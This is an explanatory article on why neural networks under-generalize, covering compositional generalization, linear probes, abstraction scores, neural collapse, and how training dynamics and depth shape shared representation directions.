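# Under-generalization in predictive models: why a model stays with shallow patterns instead of forming abstractions

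## What under-generalization is

A predictive model is a program that takes an input and computes an answer, such as the next word of a text, the label of an image, or the sum of two numbers. Developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers rather than writing the computation by hand. They supply examples with the right answers and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the formula reproduces those answers. The goal is to get right answers on inputs outside the examples, which is called generalization.

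A model under-generalizes when it fits its training data but fails to extend a rule or concept to new cases that fall under it. A well-known instance is the "Reversal Curse" of language models. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone but fails badly at naming Mary Stone's husband.

This definition covers only a model's answers. Two other terms describe how the model arrives at them. A shallow pattern is a regularity in surface features, such as which word or color co-occurs with which answer, that works on the training data but is not the underlying rule. A model has formed an abstraction when it represents a concept the same way across the contexts where that concept occurs. Good answers do not guarantee an abstraction. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025)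 hypothesizes that networks often contain several separate mechanisms for one function where a single reusable one would do. Such a network could pass every test, in which case it would not under-generalize by this definition.

### The parts of a model

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a network small enough to show all the parts. It multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W, which gives a new vector z, and then multiplies z by a second matrix W_r, which gives the output. Each such step is a layer; large networks stack many of them, with nonlinear functions in between. The vector z is the network's representation of the input, and the step from representation to answer is the readout. The entries of the two matrices are the parameters. Training adjusts them so as to lower a loss, a single number for how bad the current answers are. In this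 network the loss is

½‖W_r Z − Y‖² + (1/2γ)‖W_r‖²

where Z holds the representations of all training inputs side by side and Y holds the right answers. The first term is the squared error. The second makes large readout weights costly, and the constant γ sets how costly. It is an example of regularization, which means any pressure in training that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

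The training distribution is the source of a model's training examples and determines how often each kind appears. The test distribution is the source of the inputs used to evaluate the model. When the two are the same, a test shows whether the model can handle more examples like those it was trained on. Under-generalization is easiest to see when they differ.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines coverage as the set of inputs whose answers a learner can infer by swapping parts that the training data has shown to be interchangeable. Capacity is how much information a model's parameters can store, and modern networks have enough of it to fit even random labels perfectly, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts. Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after the model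 has fitted the training data.

### Three combinations out of four

A model is trained on colored shapes, each with a number as its answer. A blue circle has the answer 2, a red circle 3 and a blue square 6. The training data contains no red square. Under the intended rule, shape and color each contribute a fixed amount. Going from circle to square adds 4 and going from blue to red adds 1, so the red square should get 7.

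A lookup table stores the three answers and returns 0 for anything else. A second model has one adjustable term for each shape and one for each color, and adds the two that apply. The red circle and the blue square together use the same four terms as the red square and the blue circle, so the two pairs have the same total. Any setting that fits the three training cases must therefore give 3 + 6 − 2 = 7 for the fourth. Both models have zero training error.

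A third model is closer to what real networks do. It has the shape and color terms plus a term for each complete combination, all of equal strength. Many settings of the weights fit the training cases. If gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts from zero and adjusts only the readout, it reaches the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. That setting spreads each training answer over all the terms that apply, including the combination term. The red square's own combination term is never trained, so its share is missing and the prediction is 23/7, or about 3.3.

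| | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square | Red square (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Shape and color terms | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Shape, color and combination terms | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, call this shortfall a "memorization leak" and derive its size for a family of addition tasks. In these tasks the training set contains every pair in which at least one part comes from a small set of p reference values, and the values average zero. On unseen pairs the model then predicts m times the true sum, with

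m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the representation encodes single parts rather than whole combinations. When S is at its maximum of ½, the combinations have no weight, m is 1, and the model generalizes perfectly. When S is 0.4 and there is a single reference value, m is two thirds, so the model predicts 4.7 for a true sum of 7.

The formula holds only for models whose representation stays fixed while training adjusts the readout. But Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ordinary image networks on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs, and their answers for unseen pairs also shrank roughly in proportion to the correct values. Some of these networks had not fully fitted their training pairs, which may explain part of the shrinkage.

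In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) applied the four-way test to diffusion models, which produce images from a description. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. Early in training, the output resembled one of the familiar classes, and which one depended on whether size or color made the larger difference to the pixels. With more training, the models produced small blue circles. The same model can therefore fail this kind of test and pass it a few thousand steps later.

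The three training cases don't make 7 the right answer, though, because a rule on which red squares are worth 0 fits them equally well. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's version of this point. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past sums are therefore consistent with both 125 and 5 as the answer for 68 and 57. Under-generalization is likewise always relative to a rule that somebody intends, so anyone who claims that a model under-generalizes should name the rule.

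The intended rule for addition is hardly in dispute. Barman and colleagues find that models are nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they were trained on, but that accuracy collapses on longer ones. They take the sharpness of the drop as a sign that the models lack the rule, since mistakes in applying the rule should make accuracy decline gradually. None of six remedies from the literature eliminated the drop, though many moved it to longer numbers.

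### Neighboring failures

An underfitted model does not fit even its training data. A model with only one constant would predict the average, about 3.7, for every case in the table above. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) attributes underfitting to an overly restrictive model, strong regularization or insufficient training. Two of these are also suspected causes of under-generalization, so it is important to check the training error first.

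Usage of the term "overfitting" varies. *Machine learning for radiative hydrodynamics in astrophysics* (2026) applies it to any network that fits its training data perfectly but is unreliable on unseen cases, which would make under-generalization a kind of overfitting. In the narrower sense, used in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025), an overfitted model fits noise and accidents of the sample along with the real structure. This sense is more useful here because the lookup table's three stored answers are all correct, so it fails without any noise.

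In shortcut learning, a model relies on a surface feature instead of the intended one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but guessed at random when position no longer indicated the answer. It had learned a rule about position and applied it to new images, so Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure to generalize "in the intended direction". The network under-generalizes relative to the rule about shape, so shortcut learning and under-generalization overlap. The distinction is still useful because a shortcut groups cases by the wrong feature, while a lookup table does not group them at all.

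Over-generalization is applying a rule where it doesn't hold. If red squares were an exception worth 0, the additive model's answer of 7 would be an over-generalization, and the lookup table would be right by luck. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) tests for over-generalization by corrupting some of the training answers and checking whether the model still gives the rule's answer for them. A quantum model did so with up to 30% of the data corrupted. A neural model showed no clear trend and had probably overfitted many of the uncorrupted examples too.

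Some cases are hard to classify. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 480 small grid puzzles, each demonstrating a transformation with a few before-and-after pairs. They asked the models for the transformed test grid and for the rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that encodes their color, and removing the first two. That rule worked on every demonstration but produced a wrong test grid.

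Color codes are arbitrary, so this looks like a shortcut. Yet the rule applies to any grid whatever, which is not how a memorized case behaves, and the model derived it from a handful of demonstrations in its input, not from its training data. If the demonstrations count as the data, the definition above makes it under-generalization. The same study has a puzzle in the other direction. When the researchers presented the grids as images and not as text, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 at medium effort and without tools fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, although a substantial share of the rules that models stated for images captured the intended idea. There the concept seems to be in place and its application fails. (A stated rule need not be the one a model used, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, rule and grid agreed.)

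### The argument that representation and training are to blame

The usual explanation of under-generalization runs from the model's internal representation back to the conditions of training. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model carries a lesson from one input to another only if it represents the two alike in the relevant respect. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a version of this for linear readouts. They require that a readout trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify all combinations correctly, with the same probabilities whichever subset it was. The representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept. For two concepts with two values each, a permitted subset can be as small as three combinations out of four. However, Braun, Grant and Saxe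 (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show for two-layer linear networks that one and the same input-output function is compatible with nearly arbitrary hidden representations, and that low generalization error does not narrow the choice.

2. Training determines which inputs a model represents alike. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, a transformer, the network type behind current language models, gave similar representations to interchangeable pieces of input, and the similarity was stronger the more training contexts had shown the pieces to be interchangeable. But some of the outcome may be fixed before training begins, since the scale of the initial weights limits how far Yang and colleagues' network aligns a concept across contexts, and a convolutional network could not, by its design, have taken the star-and-moon shortcut.

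3. Limits of coverage, capacity and regularization can prevent the relevant likeness. Coverage has the most direct evidence: on inputs outside it, the accuracy that Chang and colleagues measured stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long they trained. Wang and Sun would look elsewhere for the cause of the Reversal Curse, because web text holds more than enough examples of reversal, and standard transformers learned it once each person entered the model as a single concept instead of a name.

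4. So these limits cause under-generalization. The step from the premises to this conclusion is open to the objection that a model may have what it needs internally and still answer wrongly, as when Park and colleagues obtained the unseen combination by intervening on their models' internal activations well before the ordinary prompt produced it.

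## Three ways a concept can be represented

The first premise of that argument requires a model to represent two inputs alike in the relevant respect, which can mean three things. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's representations, may be able to detect the concept. The concept may have the same direction in every context. Or the representations of inputs that share the concept may form a cluster, lying closer to one another than to those of other inputs. Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

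### The measures

Probe accuracy measures the first property. A probe for shape has a weight vector w and a threshold b, and it classifies an input with representation z as a square if w·z is greater than b. Its accuracy is the share of held-out inputs it classifies correctly.

For the second property, take the mean representation μ of each of the four colored shapes. The direction of the shape concept among red inputs is u_red = μ(red square) − μ(red circle), and u_blue is the same difference among blue inputs. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

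α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

The score α is 1 when the two steps point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Yang and colleagues show that α = 1 is equivalent to the formal definition of a linear representation used in language model research, which requires that changing only the concept always moves the representation in the same direction. The score does not depend on the steps' lengths, so the step from circle to square may be longer for red inputs than for blue ones.

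A linearly factored representation is stricter. Every representation in it is a sum of one vector per concept value, so the step from circle to square is exactly the same vector for both colors. To test for this, Uselis and colleagues estimate the vector for "square" by averaging the representations of all squares, whatever their color, and do the same for every other value. They then compute

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − u_shape − u_color‖² / Σ‖z‖²

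where z is an input's representation, measured from the mean of all representations, and both sums run over all inputs. An R² of 1 means that the sums reproduce every representation exactly.

The third property requires grouping the inputs. In two-step tasks, for instance, a group can be the inputs that lead to the same intermediate result. The cosine gap is the average cosine similarity between pairs from the same group minus the average between pairs from different groups.

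A noise-free example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model represents the four colored shapes as four points arranged in one of four layouts. All values below are for the shape concept.

| Layout | Probe accuracy | Abstraction score | R² | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate axis for each combination | 100% | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Shape is ±1 on one axis, color ±1 on another | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
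| Shape is ±1, color ±10 | 100% | 1 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Shape is ±10, color ±1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.97 |

The first layout is the lookup table from the previous section. A probe trained on all four points classifies them perfectly, even though red squares and blue squares have nothing in common in this layout. Fitting the points with a sum of shape and color vectors also gives an R² that looks fairly high, 0.67, because the sum captures two of the three dimensions in which the points vary. In the third layout, the shape direction is perfectly consistent but the points cluster by color.

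A probe may be unable to decode a concept even when the concept's abstraction score is 1. If shape and color share a single axis and have the same strength along it, the blue square and the red circle are represented by the same point, so no probe can distinguish them.

### When a probe carries over to a new context

Suppose researchers train a shape probe on red inputs and test it on blue ones. Yang and colleagues derive the resulting error from α. They use u_red, scaled to length 1, as the probe's weight vector, and put the threshold midway between the mean blue square and the mean blue circle. Each of these means lies half of u_blue away from the midpoint. Along the probe, the distance is only α‖u_blue‖/2, since the probe registers just the part of u_blue that points in its own direction. If the blue representations scatter around their means in a bell curve, the share that falls on the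 wrong side is about

Φ(−(‖u‖/2σ)·α)

Here u is the concept direction in the test context (u_blue in the example), ‖u‖ is its length, and σ is the standard deviation, along the probe, of test inputs with the same shape. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and α is the abstraction score.

When ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0, which is chance. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, because the probe then points away from the blue squares.

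The ratio ‖u‖/2σ matters as much as α. If the ratio is 4 instead of 2, an abstraction score of 0.5 is enough for an error of 2%. A probe may therefore transfer well only because the two classes are far apart compared with the noise.

The formula closely matched the measured transfer error in a deep network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data. They also tested the link in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, on 18 bilingual concepts such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Replacing one nonlinear function late in the network with a pass-through raised α for all 18 concepts. Transfer accuracy rose or held steady for 17, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

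The derivation uses a threshold set on the blue inputs, and a probe that keeps its threshold from the red inputs can do much worse. Suppose α is 1 and ‖u‖/2σ is 2, but changing the color from red to blue also shifts every representation by 2σ along the probe. One of the two blue shapes is then centered on the threshold, so the probe misclassifies half of its cases and the total error is 25% instead of 2%. This shift doesn't occur if the color direction is perpendicular to the shape direction.

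### Why generalization might require this geometry

According to the theorem by Uselis and colleagues mentioned earlier, generalizing to new combinations requires both a factored representation and perpendicular concept directions. The theorem covers k concepts and all combinations of their values. An encoder turns an image of each combination into a representation, and a linear readout predicts the value of each concept from it. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the text encoder's vector for "a photo of a person" can serve as the readout's weight vector for people. The same vector has to work for a cat on a person, which is common in the training images, and for a person on a cat, which is not.

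The two requirements on the readout from the previous section are called transferability (correct answers on all combinations) and stability (the same probabilities whichever permitted subset supplied the training data). A third requirement, divisibility, is that the readout assigns each combination a region of the representation space.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone requires at least k dimensions for k concepts, however many values each concept has. For example, a plane has too few dimensions for three two-valued concepts. Each concept needs a boundary, and three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of the concepts.

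The main theorem is about k two-valued concepts and a readout trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification. The permitted subsets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, each subset has 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations, depending on the rule. If the three requirements hold under either rule, the representation must be linearly factored and the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular.

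The proof uses the known result that, when a linear readout can separate the data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. Only those nearest points determine where the boundary lies, so every training point must be among them for the probabilities to stay the same under every permitted subset. All squares then get the same shape score whatever their color, so changing the color cannot move the representation along the shape readout's weight vector. Since that vector points along the step from circle to square, the color step is perpendicular to the shape step. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for this setting, that a factored representation with perpendicular directions is enough for generalization.

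### Results on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

They then measured how closely existing image models match this geometry. Besides CLIP, they tested SigLIP, which also learns from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The images came from collections built from a few concepts. In dSprites, for example, the concepts are shape, orientation, size, color, and horizontal and vertical position.

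Before computing R², Uselis and colleagues kept only the part of each representation that the concept probes use, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result. The models had an R² between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions within one concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.55. Directions from different concepts averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. So training seems to move models toward the predicted geometry, but they remain well short of it.

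To examine the link to generalization, they trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with a higher R² had higher accuracy on all three collections, and the pattern held when the training share ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% of combinations. An untrained CLIP-style encoder had low R² and low accuracy, so the size of the representation alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. But this is a correlation across models that differ in many ways. A model that is better at recognizing shapes and colors could score higher on both measures, so the result doesn't establish that factoring causes the better generalization.

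### How much the theorem assumes

Considering only linear readouts loses little generality, since most networks end in a linear layer and everything before it can be treated as the encoder. The theorem then applies to the last hidden layer and does not constrain the earlier ones. Some restriction on the readout is necessary, because a powerful enough readout could memorize an answer for each distinct representation, and almost any encoder would then count as compositional.

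A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns retraining the readout, whereas a finished model has only one readout. In the layout with a separate axis for each combination, a readout with a weight of 1 on both square axes and 0 on both circle axes classifies every shape correctly, even though the abstraction score is 0. The theorem is therefore compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that a network's input-output function barely constrains its hidden representation. But gradient descent would not learn that readout from three of the four combinations, because the training data never activate the fourth axis. Shared directions are thus necessary for learning a concept from some combinations and applying it to the rest, but not for a model that already has the right readout. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, developers train the encoder once, on one dataset, and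 they leave the effect of this assumption to future work.

The conclusion is exact only because it assumes stability. A layout with the blue circle at (−1, −1), the blue square at (1, −1), the red circle at (−1, 1) and the red square at (1, 1) is factored. If the red square moves to (1.5, 1), the layout is no longer factored, but widest-margin readouts trained on any three of the points still classify all four correctly. If it moves to (2, 1), a color readout trained without the red circle classifies that circle as blue. Correct answers therefore require only an approximate match to the predicted geometry. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization, and R² values of 0.4 to 0.6 are hard to interpret without knowing how much deviation a given task tolerates.

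### Clusters that follow the wrong division

Image classifiers often form tight clusters if training continues after they have fitted all their training data. In this state, called neural collapse, the last-layer representations of training images with the same label shrink toward a single point. The label means also spread out evenly, with equal lengths and equal angles between them once the overall mean is subtracted. With five labels, the cosine similarity approaches 1 within a label and −0.25 between labels, a cosine gap of 1.25.

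In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether such clusters depend only on the labels. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the five merged labels. The network fitted these labels fully, and its representations collapsed into five groups as expected.

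These clusters score very well on any measure based on the five labels, but they don't separate animals from vehicles, because one cluster contains both airplanes and dogs. A large cosine gap is therefore evidence of an abstraction only if the grouping matches the intended concept. It also matters which images are measured, since earlier studies disagree about whether neural collapse extends beyond the training set.

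The collapse was also incomplete. Within each of the five clusters, images from the same original class remained closer together than images from the two different classes, and this finer structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used it to recover the ten classes without their labels. They compressed the representations to two dimensions, split each cluster in two with a clustering algorithm, and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. Under the best matching of groups to real classes, the probe reached over 93% accuracy on the test images, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

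The finer structure apparently comes from the images themselves. With the CIFAR-10 classes merged into five labels, the representations formed ten clusters early in training, and the five-way division became dominant later. When the researchers instead split each class at random to get twenty labels, ten clusters again appeared first. Similarity between classes also matters. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes in twenty natural groups, a network trained on the group labels mixed up bicycles and motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. ResNet and DenseNet networks showed the finer structure on the merged CIFAR-10 labels, but VGG, an older design, did not.

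### What a probe can't establish

In the same experiment, a probe can decode a concept that the model does not use. The network trained on merged labels gives airplanes and dogs the same label, but a probe can still tell them apart with high accuracy. Probe accuracy shows only that the information is present in the representation. To find out whether the model's answers depend on it, researchers have to change the representation along the concept's direction and check whether the output changes. The intervention by Park and colleagues, which produced small blue circles before the ordinary prompt did, is evidence of this stronger kind.

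Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous. In the factored layout, with shape on one axis and color on the other, no linear probe can separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, because the two groups lie on opposite diagonals of a square. Yet a linear probe can decode shape or color perfectly on its own, and a nonlinear layer could combine them.

### Tasks that good representations do not solve

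Such combinations are one reason a well-organized representation may not be enough. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. This broad class includes the factored layout in which shape and color are equally strong, the layout with a separate axis for each combination, and mixtures of the two.

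They prove that a model with a fixed representation of this kind and a trained linear readout is limited to a particular type of answer on new inputs. It adds up one value for each component and one for each partial combination that occurred in training. If the input has only two components and the pair is new, just two values remain:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose the items A, B and C are equivalent to one another, and so are D, E and F, and the model has to judge whether two items are equivalent. From A = B and B = C it should infer A = C. Four pairs are not in the training data: A with C, D with F, A with F, and D with C. The first two should score high and the last two low. But the scores of the first two add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and the scores of the last two have the same total, so no choice of values can make the first two both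 score high and the last two both score low. The model can solve the similar task of judging which of two items ranks higher, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of one value per item.

The result shows a limit of purely factored representations. A linear readout can identify the parts of every combination from them, but it cannot fit even the training data when the answer depends on how the parts combine. To fit such data, the layer before the readout has to represent some combinations directly. The terms that represent these combinations also cause the memorization leak described earlier, so a representation that suits one task can cause errors on another.

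Such a model may fail even at tasks it can solve in principle. In one task that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied, each input has a context and two features, and each feature points to category 1 or category 2. The first feature determines the answer in the first context, and the second feature determines it in the second context. The hardest version leaves out every training case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. For two of the three remaining kinds of feature pairs, the answer is category 1 in the first context. The answer is category 2 for two of the three in the second context. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorize the rest. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on all the missing cases.

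With fixed representations, each model got either all or none of the missing cases right. On the hardest version, models succeeded only if their representation made pairs of components prominent compared with single components. Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of deep networks on image versions of the task. All three did worse than chance on the hardest version, as models using the shortcut would.

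Their proofs do not cover networks that change their representations during training, and they expect other learning mechanisms could overcome some of these limits. The deep networks' failure depended heavily on which cases were missing from training. The same kinds of network did better than chance when the training data included some of the feature pairs the hardest version left out.

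## How a shared direction forms during training

Yang and colleagues derive how the abstraction score changes throughout training for the two-layer linear network described in the first section. In that network, the matrix W produces the representation and W_r is the readout.

### Signal and interaction

The training data contains all four colored shapes in equal numbers. Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The mean input for each combination is then

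x(s, c) = x₀ + s·x_S + c·x_C + s·c·x_SC

This step requires no assumptions, because four vectors can reproduce any four means. The vector x_S represents the effect of shape alone, and x_C the effect of color alone. The vector x_SC represents their interaction, which is added for red squares and blue circles and subtracted for the other two combinations.

The step from circle to square is 2(x_S + x_SC) among red inputs and 2(x_S − x_SC) among blue ones. Without an interaction the two steps are identical, and the stronger the interaction is, the further apart they point. Yang and colleagues therefore call x_S the signal and x_SC the noise, although nothing about the interaction has to be random. They compare the two by the ratio

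ν = ‖x_SC‖² / ‖x_S‖²

If the two vectors are perpendicular, the abstraction score is α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). It is 1 when there is no interaction and 0 when the interaction is as strong as the signal, and it approaches −1 as the interaction grows.

The same decomposition works for the targets (the right answers) and for the representation. The inputs' ratio νx and the targets' ratio νy are fixed, while the representation's ratio changes during training.

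Suppose each combination has its own input axis, as in a lookup table. The four combinations are then unrelated in the inputs, so νx is 1 and the inputs' score is 0. The target is a list of three numbers: s, c, and 0.2 times s·c. The targets are almost a sum of a shape part and a color part, so νy is 0.04 and their score is 0.92.

### Where the score ends up

After unlimited training, the score of the representation is

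α = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

In the example, √(νxνy) is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This score lies between the inputs' score and the targets' score.

The square root comes from the way the representation grows. Let λ be the squared strength of the signal or of the interaction in the representation, and let λx and λy be the corresponding values in the inputs and targets. In this model the signal and the interaction grow independently of each other, each according to

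dλ/dt = 2γ·λ·λx·λy / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is the constant that sets the cost of large readout weights. As long as γλ is small, the growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to λxλy. Once γλ is large, λ grows only in proportion to √(λxλy·t). The ratio of interaction to signal then settles at √(νxνy). Neither of them ever stops growing, because a larger representation allows the same answers with smaller readout weights, and the loss penalizes only the readout weights.

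If the targets have no interaction, as when a classifier outputs shape and color as separate labels, νy is 0. The interaction in the representation then stays at its initial strength while the signal keeps growing, so the score approaches 1 whatever the inputs are.

In next-token prediction, a language model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Yang and colleagues point out that each target is a single draw from a distribution, so νy can be considerable. Random variation should average out over many examples, but a systematic dependence on combinations will not. For example, "stallion", "mare", "ram" and "ewe" each name a different combination of sex and species. If the next word is one of these four, and each has its own output, νy is 1. The final score for the concept of sex is then 0 if νx is also 1, but 0.67 if νx is 0.04, so inputs that already share a direction can partly make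 up for targets that don't.

### Why the score can peak and then fall

The initial weights affect how the score changes during training but not its final value. Yang and colleagues prove that if νxνy is between 0 and 1 and the score starts below its final value, it rises past that value to a single peak and then falls back to it.

The height of the peak depends on κ, which is γ times the initial strength of the signal in the representation. Solving their equations for the example gives the values below. The representation starts with the geometry of the inputs, as it roughly does when W is large and random.

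| Initial strength κ | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

During exponential growth, the interaction's growth rate is νxνy times the signal's, which in the example makes it 25 times slower. If both start tiny, the signal becomes large while the interaction is still negligible. The signal's growth then slows, and the interaction gradually catches up. With a large κ there is no exponential phase, so the signal never gets far ahead.

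The smaller κ is, the longer the near-perfect score lasts. A tiny quantity that grows exponentially takes time proportional to log(1/κ) to become sizeable, and the interaction takes 25 times as long as the signal. For very small κ in the example, each tenfold reduction lengthens the period above 0.95 by roughly 15 times the time the score took to reach that level. If someone stops training during this period, the score will look permanent.

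A high score early in training is weak evidence that the model's answers are correct. With a very small κ, the score passes 0.95 while the signal is still tiny and the loss has hardly fallen. The later decline in the score is expected, because the third target number depends on the combination of shape and color, and a linear readout can produce that number only from a representation that includes their interaction.

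### Rich and lazy learning

The two ends of the table correspond to two regimes of training. In lazy learning, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial parameters, so its representation stays nearly as initialized and the readout does most of the work. In rich learning, training reshapes the representation. Small initial weights lead to rich learning in this model and large ones to lazy learning. (One explanation of grokking is a late move from lazy to rich learning.)

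Lazy networks reach the same final score in theory, but they need far more time. In the example, the score takes over 500 times as long to reach 0.5 with κ = 10 as with κ = 0.01. A lazy network trained for a realistic length of time therefore keeps roughly the layout of its inputs. The first section's model with combination terms is the extreme case, because its representation did not change at all.

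But rich learning does not always produce a shared direction. Suppose the inputs have a ratio νx of 0.04, which gives a score of 0.92, and the interaction in the targets is five times as strong as the signal, so νy is 25. Then νxνy is 1, and training lowers the score to 0.

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the strength of rich learning, which is how much the representation changes, from its quality, which is how much the change improves answers on new inputs. To measure quality, the paper compares the network's test error with that of its linear approximation, whose features are fixed. On "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term adds a variable to the one before, the network's error is orders of magnitude lower than the approximation's with more than about 1,000 training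 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two perform about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

The researchers then trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a measure of quality should differ between the two. The most common measure of strength, the change in the features of the linear approximation, did not distinguish them on CIFAR-10. On staircase functions, it was higher for true labels with about 3,000 or more examples, but that difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, which barely affected the test error. A second measure, the number of last-layer features that account for 95% of the network's output, did not separate true from shuffled labels on either task. A third, which measures how much features share dimensions, separated them in the first layer of a network trained on 20,000 examples, but not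 in deeper layers.

These experiments suggest that a large change in a network's representation is poor evidence of an abstraction, though they cover only a few small networks. Yang and colleagues' law fits this, because in their model the initial weights affect how much the representation changes but not its final score. Changes to the representation still matter, since a network can beat its fixed features on staircase functions only by learning better ones.

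### The effect of depth

In a linear network with L hidden layers, the final ratio in the last hidden layer is

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

With L = 1, this is the square root from before. With four hidden layers, the example gives 0.04^0.8, or about 0.076, and the last layer's score is 0.86, up from 0.67 with one layer. The four layers' scores, in order, are 0.31, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86. Each layer multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so the representation moves from the geometry of the inputs toward that of the targets in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. As the number of layers grows, the last layer's score approaches 0.92, the score of the targets themselves.

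The formula applies only when the growth of the signal and the growth of the interaction are each spread evenly over the layers. Yang and colleagues show that this balance persists throughout training if it is present at the start.

A deeper network forms a better shared direction only if the targets have a higher score than the inputs. With the ratios swapped, so that νx is 0.04 and νy is 1, one hidden layer still gives 0.67, but four give only 0.31.

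### What nonlinear functions change

Yang and colleagues extend the theory to very wide two-layer networks whose nonlinear function is either leaky ReLU or erf. Leaky ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant ω between 0 and 1; plain ReLU is the case ω = 0. Erf is an S-shaped function.

They prove that neither function can raise a positive abstraction score, because at any moment in training, the score after the function equals the score before it times a factor between 0 and 1. For example, in the factored layout, where shape and color lie on perpendicular axes with equal strength, ReLU lowers the score from 1 to 0.47 and erf leaves it at 1, according to their formulas. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a unit that receives positive input from both "red" and "square" responds most to red squares and not at all to blue circles. Such units represent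 combinations as well as single concepts.

The choice of activation function also affects training. With erf, the final score stays close to the linear law if the function operates in its nearly linear range and the readout is weakly regularized. With ReLU, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Yang and colleagues work this out for centered data in which shape and color are equally strong, measuring the score before the ReLU. If the targets have no interaction, a linear network always ends at 1, but a ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. At νx = 4, their equation gives a final score of about −0.08, and the score approaches −1 as νx increases further. Leaky ReLU with ω = 0.5 raises the limit for a perfect score to νx = 9.

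This may explain an earlier experimental finding that networks with tanh, another S-shaped function, often have higher abstraction scores than ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that ReLU-like functions do well in next-token prediction because developers can't design clean targets there but can rely on structure in the inputs.

### Tests on larger networks

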